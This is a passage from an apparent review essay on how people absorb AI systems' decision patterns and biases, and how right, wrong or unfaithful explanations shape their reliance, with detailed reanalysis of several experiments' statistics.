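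It is unclear whether the experts were wrong to apply the pattern to Chemnitz. Bauer and colleagues describe the result as overgeneralisation, which can happen even to experts. But districts with many Green voters may be sought after in many cities for similar reasons, so somebody who knows little about Chemnitz could sensibly start from a pattern seen elsewhere. If the pattern were badly wrong there, the explanation group should have made larger errors, and Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how far their estimates were from the actual price. However, one estimate per person is too little to detect a moderate loss of accuracy, so the transfer may still have done some harm.

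The Chemnitz task was also fairly close to the original one, since the experts were still pricing apartments, on the same website and in the same sitting. Neither study tested whether beliefs carry over to very different decisions, such as a loan officer judging people in his personal life by how they charge their phones.

### Advice without explanations can leave a trace too

In both studies, people who had seen only predictions without explanations showed no significant lasting change in how they weighed features. Bauer and colleagues conclude that predictions alone are not enough to pass on what an AI system has learned, and that explanations make this possible. Several experiments have found lasting effects from unexplained advice, however, so this conclusion is too strong if it means that such advice does not affect later judgement.

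In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of 2,500 dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a majority of dark cells meant that the patient was ill, and for the other half it meant that the patient was healthy. A simulated AI labelled each image as positive or negative. It mislabelled every image with 40% dark and 60% light cells and labelled all the others correctly. People could see that these labels were wrong, and those who worked without the AI rarely misclassified such images.

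In one experiment, 100 people judged 60 images with the AI's labels and then 25 without them, while 99 others worked without the AI throughout. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the comparison with new participants and moved the AI's error to images with 60% dark cells. They also warned some participants beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

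| Share of the critical images that people misclassified | First phase | Later phase, everyone alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute (2023): AI in the first phase | 35% | 18% |
| Vicente and Matute (2023): never had the AI | 6% | 5% |
| Vicente and Matute (2026): AI in the first phase | 35% | 24% |
| Vicente and Matute (2026): AI in the first phase, after a warning | 32% | 15% |
| Vicente and Matute (2026): never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

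In both experiments, people who had used the AI without a warning kept making its characteristic mistake after it was gone, and they made it significantly more often than people who had never used the AI. In the earlier experiment, this happened even though 58% of those who had used the AI said they had detected errors in its advice. The warned group's later error rate did not differ significantly from that of people who had never used the AI or from that of the unwarned group, so these comparisons alone do not show that the warning worked.

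The error also extended to images on which the AI had never given advice. The later phase of the 2023 experiment included images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had used the AI put 58% of these images in the category that matched its bias, while people who had not used it put 43% there. This may not be a separate effect. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), discussing a related experiment on 86 medical students, points out that the AI's systematic error amounts to a shifted threshold for the proportion of dark cells. Someone who has learned to call an image "mostly dark" at 40% instead of 50% will misjudge the 40% images and also call the evenly divided ones dark.

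Vicente and Matute consider the alternative that people had stopped looking carefully while the AI labelled the images and needed time to start again. If so, the errors should fade as people keep working alone. In a further experiment from 2023, 98 people judged 40 images with the AI and then 40 without it. They misclassified 37% of the critical images in the first phase and 33% in the second, with no significant decline even towards the end. People who started without the AI misclassified only 7%. A learned threshold fits these results better than a slow return of attention, but the 2023 experiment in the table, where errors roughly halved after the AI was removed, is consistent with both.

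In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found a gradual drift of the same kind. Participants saw sets of twelve faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were more happy or more sad on average. After giving an initial answer, they saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI called about 65% of the sets "more sad", although exactly half were. Participants had called 49.9% of the sets sad before they saw any of the AI's answers. The share of sad judgements among their initial answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials with the AI to 61.4% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead, and knew it, did not drift.

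Participants could not have been copying the AI's answer, since they had not seen it yet. But they worked with the AI throughout, so this was not an unaided test like the one at the end of the investment game. In a study of AI-generated pictures, Glickman and Sharot did test people after exposure had ended. They showed participants portraits of "financial managers" generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Asked afterwards who in a line-up of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, participants chose the white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4% before. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The pictures influenced people's choices shortly afterwards, even though they contained no advice or explanations.

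The same mechanism can also help people. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots was drifting to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their own first estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while working with a biased algorithm shifted them towards its bias. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures both influenced them equally.

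There are signs of this outside the laboratory too. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions for children with a kidney condition. Their own decisions changed, and Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria.

### Why the experiments disagree about opaque predictions

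The most likely reason is that some patterns are easier than others to pick up from the AI's answers alone. In the cell images, the only relevant thing that varied was the balance of dark and light, and the AI made the same mistake ten times in 60 images. People could infer its rule, or absorb it without paying close attention. The investors saw borrowers with ten traits each and twenty yes-or-no predictions. It would be very hard to work out from these that competitiveness counted heavily against a borrower, but the LIME bars showed it directly. The estate agents' task was somewhere in between, with three varying characteristics and eight predicted prices.

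The evidence that opaque predictions had no lasting effect on the investors and estate agents is also weaker than it looks, because a change that is not statistically significant may still be real. The investors who had seen only predictions were right more often at the end than at the start, and almost as often as when they had the AI's help. They may have improved through practice, or they may have learned something from the predictions that did not show up in the weight they gave any single trait. Among the estate agents, seeing a predicted price without the SHAP values raised the estimated weight on those values by 0.083. This estimate is too uncertain to count as a finding, but Bauer and colleagues note that people who see high predictions may adjust their beliefs upwards, which would produce such a link.

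So people can learn an AI system's decision patterns with or without explanations. The evidence from the investors and estate agents supports the narrower claim that when a case has several features, explanations make it much easier to learn which ones the AI relies on. An experiment could test this by giving people advice with or without explanations on tasks where the AI's rule is easy or hard to guess. If the claim is right, explanations should change later decisions a lot when the rule is hard to guess and only a little when it is easy.

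### Minutes, not weeks

All of these experiments measured what people did shortly after they had seen the AI's output. The 2026 experiment with cell images took participants about 13 minutes. Glickman and Sharot say that further research must establish how long the bias they observed lasts, which they expect to depend on how long people were exposed to it and how conspicuous it was. A belief formed from twenty bar charts might be gone the next day. But a loan officer who sees such charts every working day gets far more exposure than any participant did. The officer also gets occasional feedback from loans that go bad, which the investors and estate agents never had.

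Neither of Bauer and colleagues' studies seems to have been replicated with a delay of days or weeks before the final test. The same team's 2025 experiment with plots of an AI's overall behaviour found no change in how estate agents weighed features, but it is weak evidence against the earlier result because it used a different kind of explanation and too few prices.

Other recent studies have tested people after taking an AI assistant away, with mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people who lost access to an assistant after 10 to 15 minutes did worse on their own and gave up more often than people who had never had one. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm. Participants looked for the root cause of a problem, some with an assistant, and then answered questions about the task without it. Among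 those with less education, people who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not. But the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so the gain may reflect a better understanding of that problem rather than a skill they could use on others.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed participants for four weeks as they judged whether claims were true or false before, during and after conversations with an AI system. The conversations helped them judge the claims discussed, but when they then judged new claims alone, their accuracy fell steadily from week to week, and more steeply than it did at baseline. Their accuracy should have risen if they were learning more about what makes a claim credible. The study measured the effect of whole conversations, which included both the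 AI system's verdicts and its reasons, so it cannot show what the reasons contributed on their own.

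## Why do people accept some explanations and ignore others?

After the explanations were gone, the investors kept giving competitiveness and patience extra weight but went back to their old view of agreeableness. Bauer and colleagues point out that the explanations had agreed with what investors already thought about competitive and patient borrowers, but contradicted their heavy reliance on agreeableness.

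This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits one's beliefs and discount information that doesn't. Bauer and colleagues explain it using Vandenbosch and Higgins's 1996 distinction between mental model maintenance and mental model building. In maintenance, a person fits new information into her existing beliefs, which stay the same or get stronger. In building, she restructures her beliefs because the information doesn't fit. An investor who distrusts competitive people and sees a long red bar for competitiveness only has to become more confident in what she already believes. An investor who judges people mainly by agreeableness and sees almost no bar for it has to replace her main rule. Building takes more effort and is more distressing, so we would expect people to do it less often.

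The investment game alone is weak evidence for this because it compares only one contradicted belief with two confirmed ones. The contradicting bar was also short and the confirming bars were long, so people who looked only at the longest bars would have produced the same pattern.

The contrast between the traits is also less sharp than it sounds. In an analysis that leaves out people who always or never invested, explanations changed the lasting weight on competitiveness by 0.050, on patience by 0.038 and on agreeableness by 0.024, each time in the direction of the bars. The standard errors are between 0.016 and 0.020, so the change for agreeableness could be zero or as large as the other two.

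### A test with estate agents

The estate agents had stated their beliefs in euros before and after seeing SHAP values, which allowed a more direct test. Bauer and colleagues counted a belief as confirmed if it had the same sign as the average SHAP value the agent saw for that characteristic. The explanations confirmed 49.6% of the beliefs. The researchers then estimated how strongly later beliefs shifted towards the SHAP values, using 708 pairs of earlier and later beliefs and a regression like the one based on DeGroot's model. The agents had also rated their confidence in each belief from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counted as high.

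| | Pull of a conflicting explanation | Extra pull if it confirmed the belief | Total pull of a confirming explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 0.303 | +0.166 | 0.469 |
| Low-confidence beliefs | 0.344 | +0.107 (not significant) | 0.451 |
| High-confidence beliefs | 0.145 | +0.301 | 0.446 |

To see what these numbers mean, take two experts who both see that a high share of Green voters adds €650 to the price per square metre. One believed beforehand that it adds €200, and the other that it subtracts €200. The regression gives an old belief a weight of 0.492, so, leaving its smaller terms aside, it puts their new beliefs at:

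- 0.492 × €200 + 0.469 × €650 = €403
- 0.492 × (−€200) + 0.303 × €650 = €99

The first expert closed 45% of the gap between her belief and the explanation, and the second closed 35%. But the second expert's belief started further from the explanation and moved more in euros (€299 compared with €203). So, on average, the experts gave less weight to explanations that contradicted them but did not ignore them.

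Bauer and colleagues could not randomly assign which experts had their beliefs confirmed, since that depended on what each expert already believed. Experts whose beliefs had the same sign as the SHAP values may have known the market better. If they knew why greener districts cost more, they may have found the figure easier to understand and remember.

### Confident experts resist contradiction

The last column of the table is almost the same for confident and unsure experts, but a conflicting explanation influenced unsure experts more than twice as strongly as confident ones. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, describes a similar finding about advice from other people. In an earlier experiment, people bet on their own judgements and could change the bet after seeing a partner's. Agreement raised their confidence more than disagreement lowered it, and they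 considered the strength of a partner's opinion only when it confirmed their own.

The evidence that confidence increases the asymmetry is weaker than it looks in the table. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if it is the same size in both. The two estimates of extra pull, 0.107 and 0.301, come from separate regressions with standard errors of 0.077 and 0.094. The estimates differ by 0.194, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.077² + 0.094²) ≈ 0.12. The difference is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about two. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the beliefs came from only 59 people and each person's twelve answers are unlikely to be independent.

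Defining confirmation by sign alone is also crude. An expert who thinks that Green voters add €2,000 and sees a figure of €650 learns that she is badly wrong, yet her belief counts as confirmed because both numbers are positive. In their online appendix, Bauer and colleagues try a stricter rule, under which a belief is confirmed only if it is closer to the SHAP value than to either zero or the nearer end of the slider, which runs from −€2,500 to €2,500.

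| Extra pull of a confirming explanation | Same sign | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | +0.166 | −0.123 (not significant) |
| Low-confidence beliefs | +0.107 (not significant) | −0.324 |
| High-confidence beliefs | +0.301 | +0.231 |

The main findings are robust to this change only for confident experts, although Bauer and colleagues consider them robust in general. The overall asymmetry disappears, and for unsure experts it reverses. The gap between the two groups grows to about three standard errors. These estimates need some caution, because a belief that counts as confirmed under the stricter rule is usually close to the SHAP value, which makes it hard to separate their influences in a regression. The best reading of both analyses is that confident experts discounted explanations that contradicted them, but there is no solid evidence that experts in general did so.

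### Would a rational person do the same?

Bauer and colleagues argue that a Bayesian, someone who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with her. This is right if she knows how reliable the AI's explanations are, but the estate agents didn't know, and nobody told them afterwards whether the AI had been right.

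A Bayesian who is unsure about a source has to judge it partly by what it reports. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) shows that she will think more highly of a source whose reports match her prior beliefs. If you are fairly sure that it rained yesterday, a newspaper that reports sunshine is probably a bad one. In the paper's model, news firms therefore slant their reports towards what customers already believe, even though this can leave everyone worse off.

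The same reasoning can produce the estate agents' asymmetry. Suppose an expert gives even odds that the AI understands the housing market. If it does, she should move halfway to its figure, and if it doesn't, she should keep her belief. The AI's figure is €650, as before, and the likelihoods are invented:

- She believed +€200, so the figure is €450 away. Suppose a gap of this size is twice as likely with a good AI as with a bad one. She now thinks the AI is good with probability 2/3, and moves 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 of the way.
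- She believed −€200, so the figure is €850 away. Suppose a gap of this size is half as likely with a good AI as with a bad one. She now thinks the AI is good with probability 1/3, and moves 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of the way.

The confirming explanation gets twice the weight of the conflicting one, though this expert has no wish to be proved right. Confidence doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. The surer she is of her belief, the more a distant figure counts against the AI, so a confident Bayesian should also be harder to move with a conflicting explanation. (Neither account predicts the reversal for unsure experts under the stricter rule.)

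Bauer and colleagues had told the investors how accurate the AI was on test data. But a model can predict repayment well while its bars give a misleading picture of any one trait, so the investors could not tell from its accuracy how far to trust the bars.

Bauer and colleagues suggest a rival account based on motives. People enjoy being right, they propose, and following a prediction whose reasons contradict their own would mean admitting to themselves that they had been wrong. Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024) take a position in between. In *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, they argue that people can end up with confirmation bias because they reason in an approximately Bayesian way.

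What would help depends on which account is right. If people discount explanations that contradict them because they doubt the AI, evidence of its quality should make them listen. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, slant becomes less severe when customers get independent evidence of the truth. If people are protecting their self-esteem, evidence of the AI's quality may help much less.

### An experiment that could separate the accounts

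Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment to distinguish motivated reasoning from Bayesian updating. Participants gave their median belief about a question, the value they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A source then told them that the true answer was higher or lower. Since participants considered both equally likely, the message carried no information about the source's reliability, and a Bayesian would not have trusted the source any more or less after hearing it. Thaler nevertheless found evidence of politically motivated reasoning on topics including immigration, crime and climate change.

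The design could be adapted to explanations. Suppose an estate agent who is convinced that Green voters raise prices gives €400 as her median estimate of the effect. She then learns whether an AI puts the effect above or below €400. A coin toss has decided whether this AI is well trained or answers at random, and she has to say how likely it is to be the well-trained one. "Above" supports her conviction and "below" weakens it, but neither is evidence about the AI. Because €400 is her median, she should expect each answer half the time from either system, so a Bayesian would answer 50% in both cases. If agents trusted the AI more after "above", uncertainty about its quality could not explain why. No experiment on AI explanations seems to have done this yet.

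### First impressions

People also judge an AI system by how well it did when they first used it. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) had 110 students search 30 cooking videos to check whether kitchen staff were following rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". The students used an AI tool that recognised some ingredients reliably and others badly. They all checked the same rules, but half started with rules the tool handled well and half with rules it handled badly. Some students in each half saw explanations, which included the video segments behind an answer and the tool's confidence in each object it had detected.

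Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they relied on the tool too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes, but they underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. They also reported using the explanations less, so seeing a tool's weaknesses first may lead people to neglect later explanations, including good ones.

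Explanations did not remove the effect of order on mistakes. They also did not help students predict what the tool would find in a given picture. Students with and without explanations were correct about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but those with explanations were more confident in their predictions.

A Bayesian would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence in any order. But the students chose their own searches, and someone who lost faith in the tool early may have gone on to see less of what it could do. An order effect may therefore be no better proof of irrational learning than the asymmetry is.

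Newer and larger experiments found much smaller effects. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) showed participants blurred photographs with a box that supposedly marked where an image classifier had found a face. Participants confirmed the box or dragged it to the right place. Halfway through the first experiment, which had 359 participants, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80%, fell from 80% to 40%, or stayed at 60%.

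The order mattered only for the classifier's wrong boxes on difficult images. On those, participants' final boxes overlapped with the classifier's by 19% if they had seen most of its errors early, and by 24% in the other two groups. All three groups rated the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically. In the second experiment, 354 people did two sessions with a short wait in between. They were told that the classifier was being updated during the wait with feedback from all users. Its accuracy in the first session had no effect on how far they agreed with it in the second. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations after an update.

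The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Participants could usually see whether a box was on a face, so they had little need to rely on the classifier's reputation. Reputation had some effect on the difficult images, probably because participants couldn't be sure of those. A loan officer looking at a SHAP value is closer to the situation of participants judging the difficult images.

### Could the same explanations drive people apart?

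Bauer and colleagues infer from the asymmetry that explanations may make each person's decisions more consistent but increase the differences between people. A loan officer who becomes surer of a few rules will apply them more regularly. But if officers start with different rules and each becomes surer of her own, an applicant's chances will depend more on who handles the file. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that sometimes counts being female against an applicant. Recruiters who already think women are less productive would take this as confirmation, while other recruiters would not change their minds. Predictions without explanations may instead make people's decisions more alike, as they did in work by Fügener and colleagues that Bauer and colleagues cite.

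The estimates from the estate agents support only part of this inference. The two experts began €400 apart, at +€200 and −€200, and ended up €304 apart after seeing the same explanation. Under the estimates for high-confidence beliefs, they would still be about €394 apart. If confident experts had given confirming and conflicting explanations equal weight, the gap would have halved. So selective learning can preserve a disagreement that shared information should reduce, but a single consistent explanation is not enough to widen it.

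Explanations that vary from case to case could strengthen people's existing beliefs. If a balcony adds to the predicted price of some apartments and lowers that of others, a confident expert who likes balconies would give the positive figures about three times the weight of the negative ones (0.446 compared with 0.145). A confident sceptic would do the reverse. After enough apartments, both could feel that the AI had proved them right. In a theoretical model of a similar process by Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, people judge sources by comparing them with their own reasoning. Small biases in that reasoning can cause large differences in whom they trust and what they believe, even when everybody sees a diverse set of sources.

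In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), by contrast, people judged news articles with the help of explanations written by a GPT model, and their political leanings had little effect on their decisions, even though politics is where one would most expect people to accept only what suits them. The explanations raised confidence in all groups, even when the AI's answer differed from the reference label, and they were more persuasive when they pointed to explicit evidence of bias in the article. The greater danger in that study seems to be that everyone accepts the same mistake. A direct test of whether explanations make people's beliefs diverge would compare how far apart those beliefs are before and after people see the same explanations. The estate agents' slider settings already contain the data for this test.

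## What happens to joint decisions when the explanation is wrong?

A convincing explanation can lead people to accept bad advice, and a poor one can lead them to reject good advice. Morrison and colleagues measured both errors in their bird experiment, where people identified each of twelve birds before and after seeing the AI's advice. The advice and the explanation could each be right or wrong, and participants got no feedback between birds.

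The 136 participants came from birdwatching and conservation groups and from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. They first took a quiz on six birds. Three were easy, such as the Herring Gull, and three were hard, such as the female Hooded Warbler, which looks quite unlike the male. Morrison and colleagues used the results to sort the participants into 83 experts, who scored 84% on average, and 53 non-experts, who scored 39%. About half of each group got text explanations, and the rest got photographs.

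### Two ways of relying on an AI correctly

A person who starts out wrong should listen to right advice, and a person who starts out right should ignore wrong advice. Morrison and colleagues took a measure for each from earlier research:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people kept when the advice was wrong.

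Suppose an expert at first misnames four birds that the AI names correctly, then adopts the AI's answer for three of them. Her relative AI reliance is 3/4, or 0.75. She also correctly names three birds that the AI gets wrong, but keeps her answer for only one, so her relative self-reliance is 1/3, or about 0.33. Low relative AI reliance means underreliance on the AI, and low relative self-reliance means overreliance.

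Morrison and colleagues then introduced a measure called Deception of Reliance, which is the score with right explanations minus the score with wrong ones. Among experts who saw photographs, relative AI reliance was 0.16 higher with right explanations, but relative self-reliance was 0.28 lower (0.29 compared with 0.57). The two differences can be combined into a single distance:

√(0.16² + (−0.28)²) = √(0.0256 + 0.0784) ≈ 0.32

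This distance is hard to interpret because squaring removes the signs. Wrong photographs made experts worse at following right advice but better at resisting wrong advice. A group that became worse at both by the same amounts would also score 0.32. The distance can't be negative either, so chance alone will push it above zero. The separate differences are more informative:

| Right minus wrong explanations | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Combined distance |
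|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, photographs | +0.16 (p = 0.10) | −0.28 (p < 0.001) | 0.32 |
| Non-experts, photographs | +0.26 (p = 0.01) | No clear difference | 0.26 |
| Experts, text | Small | +0.09 (p = 0.41) | 0.11 |
| Non-experts, text | +0.03 (p = 0.68) | No clear difference | 0.06 |

Experts gave up more of their right answers when the photographs fitted the AI's wrong advice. This is the clearest result, and the regression coefficient and the averages both support it, although one sentence in the paper describes the opposite. The evidence that wrong photographs also made experts reject right advice is weaker. None of the differences for text can be distinguished from chance. Morrison and colleagues warn against comparing the two formats directly, because a wrong sentence contained a factual error while wrong photographs showed other species.

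### Non-experts lost right answers

| Share of birds named correctly | Alone | With AI, right explanations | With AI, wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, text | 6.3% | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| Non-experts, photographs | 8.3% | 49.3% | 36.7% |
| Experts, text | 48.2% | Above 50% | Above 50% |
| Experts, photographs | 45.8% | Above 50% | Above 50% |

The AI identified half of these birds correctly, so someone who always copied it would have scored 50%. Non-experts who saw correct explanations scored very close to that. With wrong photographs, their accuracy was 12.7 percentage points lower, almost entirely because they rejected correct advice. In about 46% of their cases (half of 92%), their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was correct. They accepted the advice in those cases 26 percentage points less often when the photographs were wrong, which accounts for about 12 points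 of the loss (0.46 × 0.26 ≈ 0.12).

The falls in accuracy amount to 19 of 150 decisions for photographs and 10 of 168 for text. Morrison and colleagues did not report a significance test for them. If every decision is treated as independent, the fall is roughly 2.2 standard errors for photographs and 1.1 for text, so only the fall for photographs is reasonably good evidence of harm.

The experiment provides very little evidence on whether non-experts can resist wrong advice, because their first answers were right in only 21 cases with text and 25 with photographs. If these cases were split evenly between right and wrong advice, only ten to thirteen in each group involved wrong advice. The shortage also shows in the regression on self-reliance with text, where the coefficient for expertise is 15.89 with a standard error of 592. Estimates like this typically occur when one group has almost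 no cases of one outcome.

Experts working with the AI were right about 57% of the time with text and 55% with photographs, more often than either the experts or the AI alone. Researchers call this complementary team performance, and it is often the goal of giving people AI advice. But the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 50% for the study. These experts would find it much harder to improve on the AI at its usual accuracy of 86%.

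### Consistency as a sign of right advice

Morrison and colleagues think that experts took three matching photographs as a sign that the AI's confidence was high, and mixed photographs as a sign that it was low. Some comments in the final survey support this. One participant wanted the AI to use assertive language "when all of the reference pictures match up" and no other species looks similar.

But the photographs may also have given experts direct evidence about the bird. They showed a mixture of species in 90% of the wrong explanations for right advice, but in only 40% of those for wrong advice. In the rest, all the photographs showed the same species, but not the one the AI had named. Sometimes it was the true species, which gave an expert who had already identified the bird correctly a good reason to keep her answer. Researchers could test how much this matters by comparing wrong explanations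 that showed the true species with those that showed a mixture.

It is often sensible to treat a coherent explanation as a sign of right advice. Suppose an AI is right 86% of the time, and that its photographs match its answer in 90% of the cases where it is right but only 30% of those where it is wrong. (The last two figures are invented.) Among cases with matching photographs, the advice is right with probability

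0.86 × 0.90 / (0.86 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.30) ≈ 0.95.

Among cases where they don't match, it is right with probability

0.86 × 0.10 / (0.86 × 0.10 + 0.14 × 0.70) ≈ 0.47.

A birdwatcher who accepts advice that comes with matching photographs, and thinks twice about advice that doesn't, is using the system well. This habit was useless in the experiment because the researchers gave right and wrong advice equal shares of matching and non-matching photographs, so the advice had a 50% chance of being right in either case. Participants got no feedback, so they could not find this out. What the paper calls deception is therefore partly a reasonable habit applied where it doesn't work. Whether people would be misled in practice depends on how often a particular system gives coherent explanations for its mistakes.

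The accuracy of the AI matters just as much. Imagine that an expert names 46% of birds correctly on her own, and that wrong photographs affect her as they did the experts in the study:

- When the advice is right, they cost her 0.54 × 0.16 ≈ 8.6 percentage points of accuracy.
- When the advice is wrong, they save her 0.46 × 0.28 ≈ 12.9 points.

Wrong photographs raise her overall accuracy by about 2 points if the AI is right half the time, but lower it by about 6 points if the AI is right 86% of the time. This calculation assumes that her reactions and her own accuracy stay the same, which is unlikely, because people adjust to a system's track record and an AI tends to make more mistakes on difficult birds. Still, it shows that the same behaviour can look helpful or harmful depending on how many AI mistakes the researchers include in the experiment.

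Each score was also based on few cases. An expert saw only three birds of each combination, and her self-reliance score included only those she had first named correctly, usually one or two. For the 42 experts shown photographs, that makes roughly 58 decisions per combination. "Wrong" also covered a wide range of errors. A sentence with one false detail counted as wrong even if the rest was true, and so did a set of photographs with one picture of the right species and two of very similar ones. The weak results for text might mean that people overlook factual errors, or that a slightly wrong colour on a small bird seldom matters.

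### Tone and thinking style

Each explanation had an assertive ("definitely", "clearly"), cautious ("might be", "appears to be") or neutral tone. Tone had no detectable effect on either kind of reliance, either for text explanations or for those with photographs. Participants saw only one bird per tone for each combination of advice and explanation, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. Morrison and colleagues discuss a 2023 experiment by Calisto and colleagues in which the best tone for radiologists reading mammograms depended on their expertise.

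In the survey, 31 participants wanted the tone to reflect the AI's confidence in the particular answer, while 10 wanted it to suit their own knowledge or confidence. Some of those 10 wanted assertive language when they were unsure, which would make them more likely to follow a mistake that was stated confidently.

People may also differ in how well they process words and pictures. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) examined this with a questionnaire on verbal and visual thinking. Its sample and average scores are identical to those of the 2024 paper, so it is a second analysis of the same experiment rather than a replication. Using a regression that allows for differences between individuals, it again found that wrong explanations reduced relative AI reliance and increased relative self-reliance. It found no overall effect of wrong explanations on accuracy, which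 is less surprising given that wrong photographs helped experts in some cases and hurt them in others.

Participants with a verbal style seemed most vulnerable to wrong text. They named 63.5% of birds correctly with right explanations and 51.0% with wrong ones, while those with a visual style fell from 50.0% to 44.0%. But the verbal group's percentages could have come from as few as 16 people, and in the regression, thinking style did not significantly change the effect of wrong explanations on reliance or accuracy. The printed breakdown of the 63.5% is also impossible, because it gives 60.7% for experts and 50% for non-experts, both below the group's average. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists dispute whether cognitive styles are a sound concept. The results are too weak to justify matching explanations to a person's style.

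### Explanations that do not match the model

Another way to make an explanation bad is to take it from a different model. Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022), in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, did this with 167 people who predicted the final grades of Portuguese school students. Participants first made 30 predictions with feedback to learn about the task and the AI. In each of the next 30 test cases, they made a prediction, saw the AI's, and could revise their own. The response shift is the difference between a participant's first and final predictions.

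Some participants worked with a good model and others with a poor one, whose typical error was about 40% larger. They saw a LIME explanation of the model they worked with, a LIME explanation of the other model, or no explanation.

| Comparison | Good model | Poor model |
|---|---|---|
| Error with matching explanation, compared with mismatched | Lower | Lower |
| Error with matching explanation, compared with none | Lower | No clear difference |
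| Shift with matching explanation, compared with mismatched | No clear difference | Larger |
| Shift with matching explanation, compared with none | Smaller | No clear difference |

People who worked with the good model made the smallest errors when they saw its own explanations, although they moved less towards its predictions than people who saw none. A large shift is therefore a poor measure of success. The explanations may have helped people decide when to move and how far. (The paper's discussion describes explanations as increasing the shift, but its own comparisons do not support this.)

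With the poor model, people who saw mismatched explanations adjusted their estimates less and made larger errors than those who saw the model's own explanations. The mismatched explanations came from the better model, so they may well have been a better guide to which facts about a student matter. They could have helped if people had used the bars only to learn about students. The result fits the idea that people use an explanation partly to judge the advice it accompanies, and trust the advice less when the two don't match.

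But the differences are less certain than they look. Each combination of model and explanation had only about 28 people. Shafti and colleagues averaged people's answers for each student and compared the averages, which doesn't account for the possibility that one group contained better guessers. The two models also differed only in how the researchers had trained them, so some of their explanations may have been quite similar.

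Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, made explanations unfaithful by choosing them at random. Their 286 participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again with a classifier's answers on screen. Some groups also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either those that had most influenced the classifier or four random ones. To check the difference, the researchers showed the classifiers only the highlighted words. The classifiers repeated their original answer at least 97% of the time with the faithful highlights and between 72% and 77% of the time with the random ones.

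The experiment used three classifiers, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. The table shows people's average trust on a questionnaire, and how often they switched to the classifier's label when theirs was right and the classifier's was wrong.

| | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate: trust | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 97% accurate: adopted an error | 36% | 17% | 6% |
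| 76% accurate: trust | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 76% accurate: adopted an error | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| 3% accurate: trust | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3% accurate: adopted an error | 7% | 7% | 9% |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than explanations did, and no type of highlighting made people trust the classifier that was nearly always wrong. With the classifier that was 76% accurate, random highlights reduced trust. When people had made the same mistake as this classifier, they corrected it 19% of the time with random highlights, compared with 9% with faithful highlights and 5% with none. Poor explanations seem to have made people more cautious.

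With the best classifier, people who saw faithful highlights were the most likely to adopt its errors, though they reported less trust in it than people who saw no highlights. As in the bird study, an explanation that fitted the advice made a mistake more persuasive. But this classifier, which was 97% accurate, made about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person had only one chance to adopt an error. With around 32 people per group, 36% is about a dozen people and 6% is two. Papenmeier and colleagues call this measure ambiguous and highly variable.

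### False reasons for right answers

An explanation can fit the AI's advice and still be false. *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes coherence, which is whether an explanation fits the advice, from relevance, which is whether it fits the case. In one of the paper's puzzles, the task is to find the word in a list that does not belong. The AI picks "flowers", which is right because the other words are all names of flowers, but its explanation says that they are colours. This explanation is coherent, because it would justify the answer if it were true, but it is not relevant, because it is wrong about the words in the puzzle.

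In one study, 22 master's students in artificial intelligence worked on 19 logic puzzles with a simulated version of ChatGPT that gave prepared answers. Thirteen of the answers were right, and nine of these came at the start to build trust. Seven of the right answers had good explanations, and six had misleading ones of the "colours" kind.

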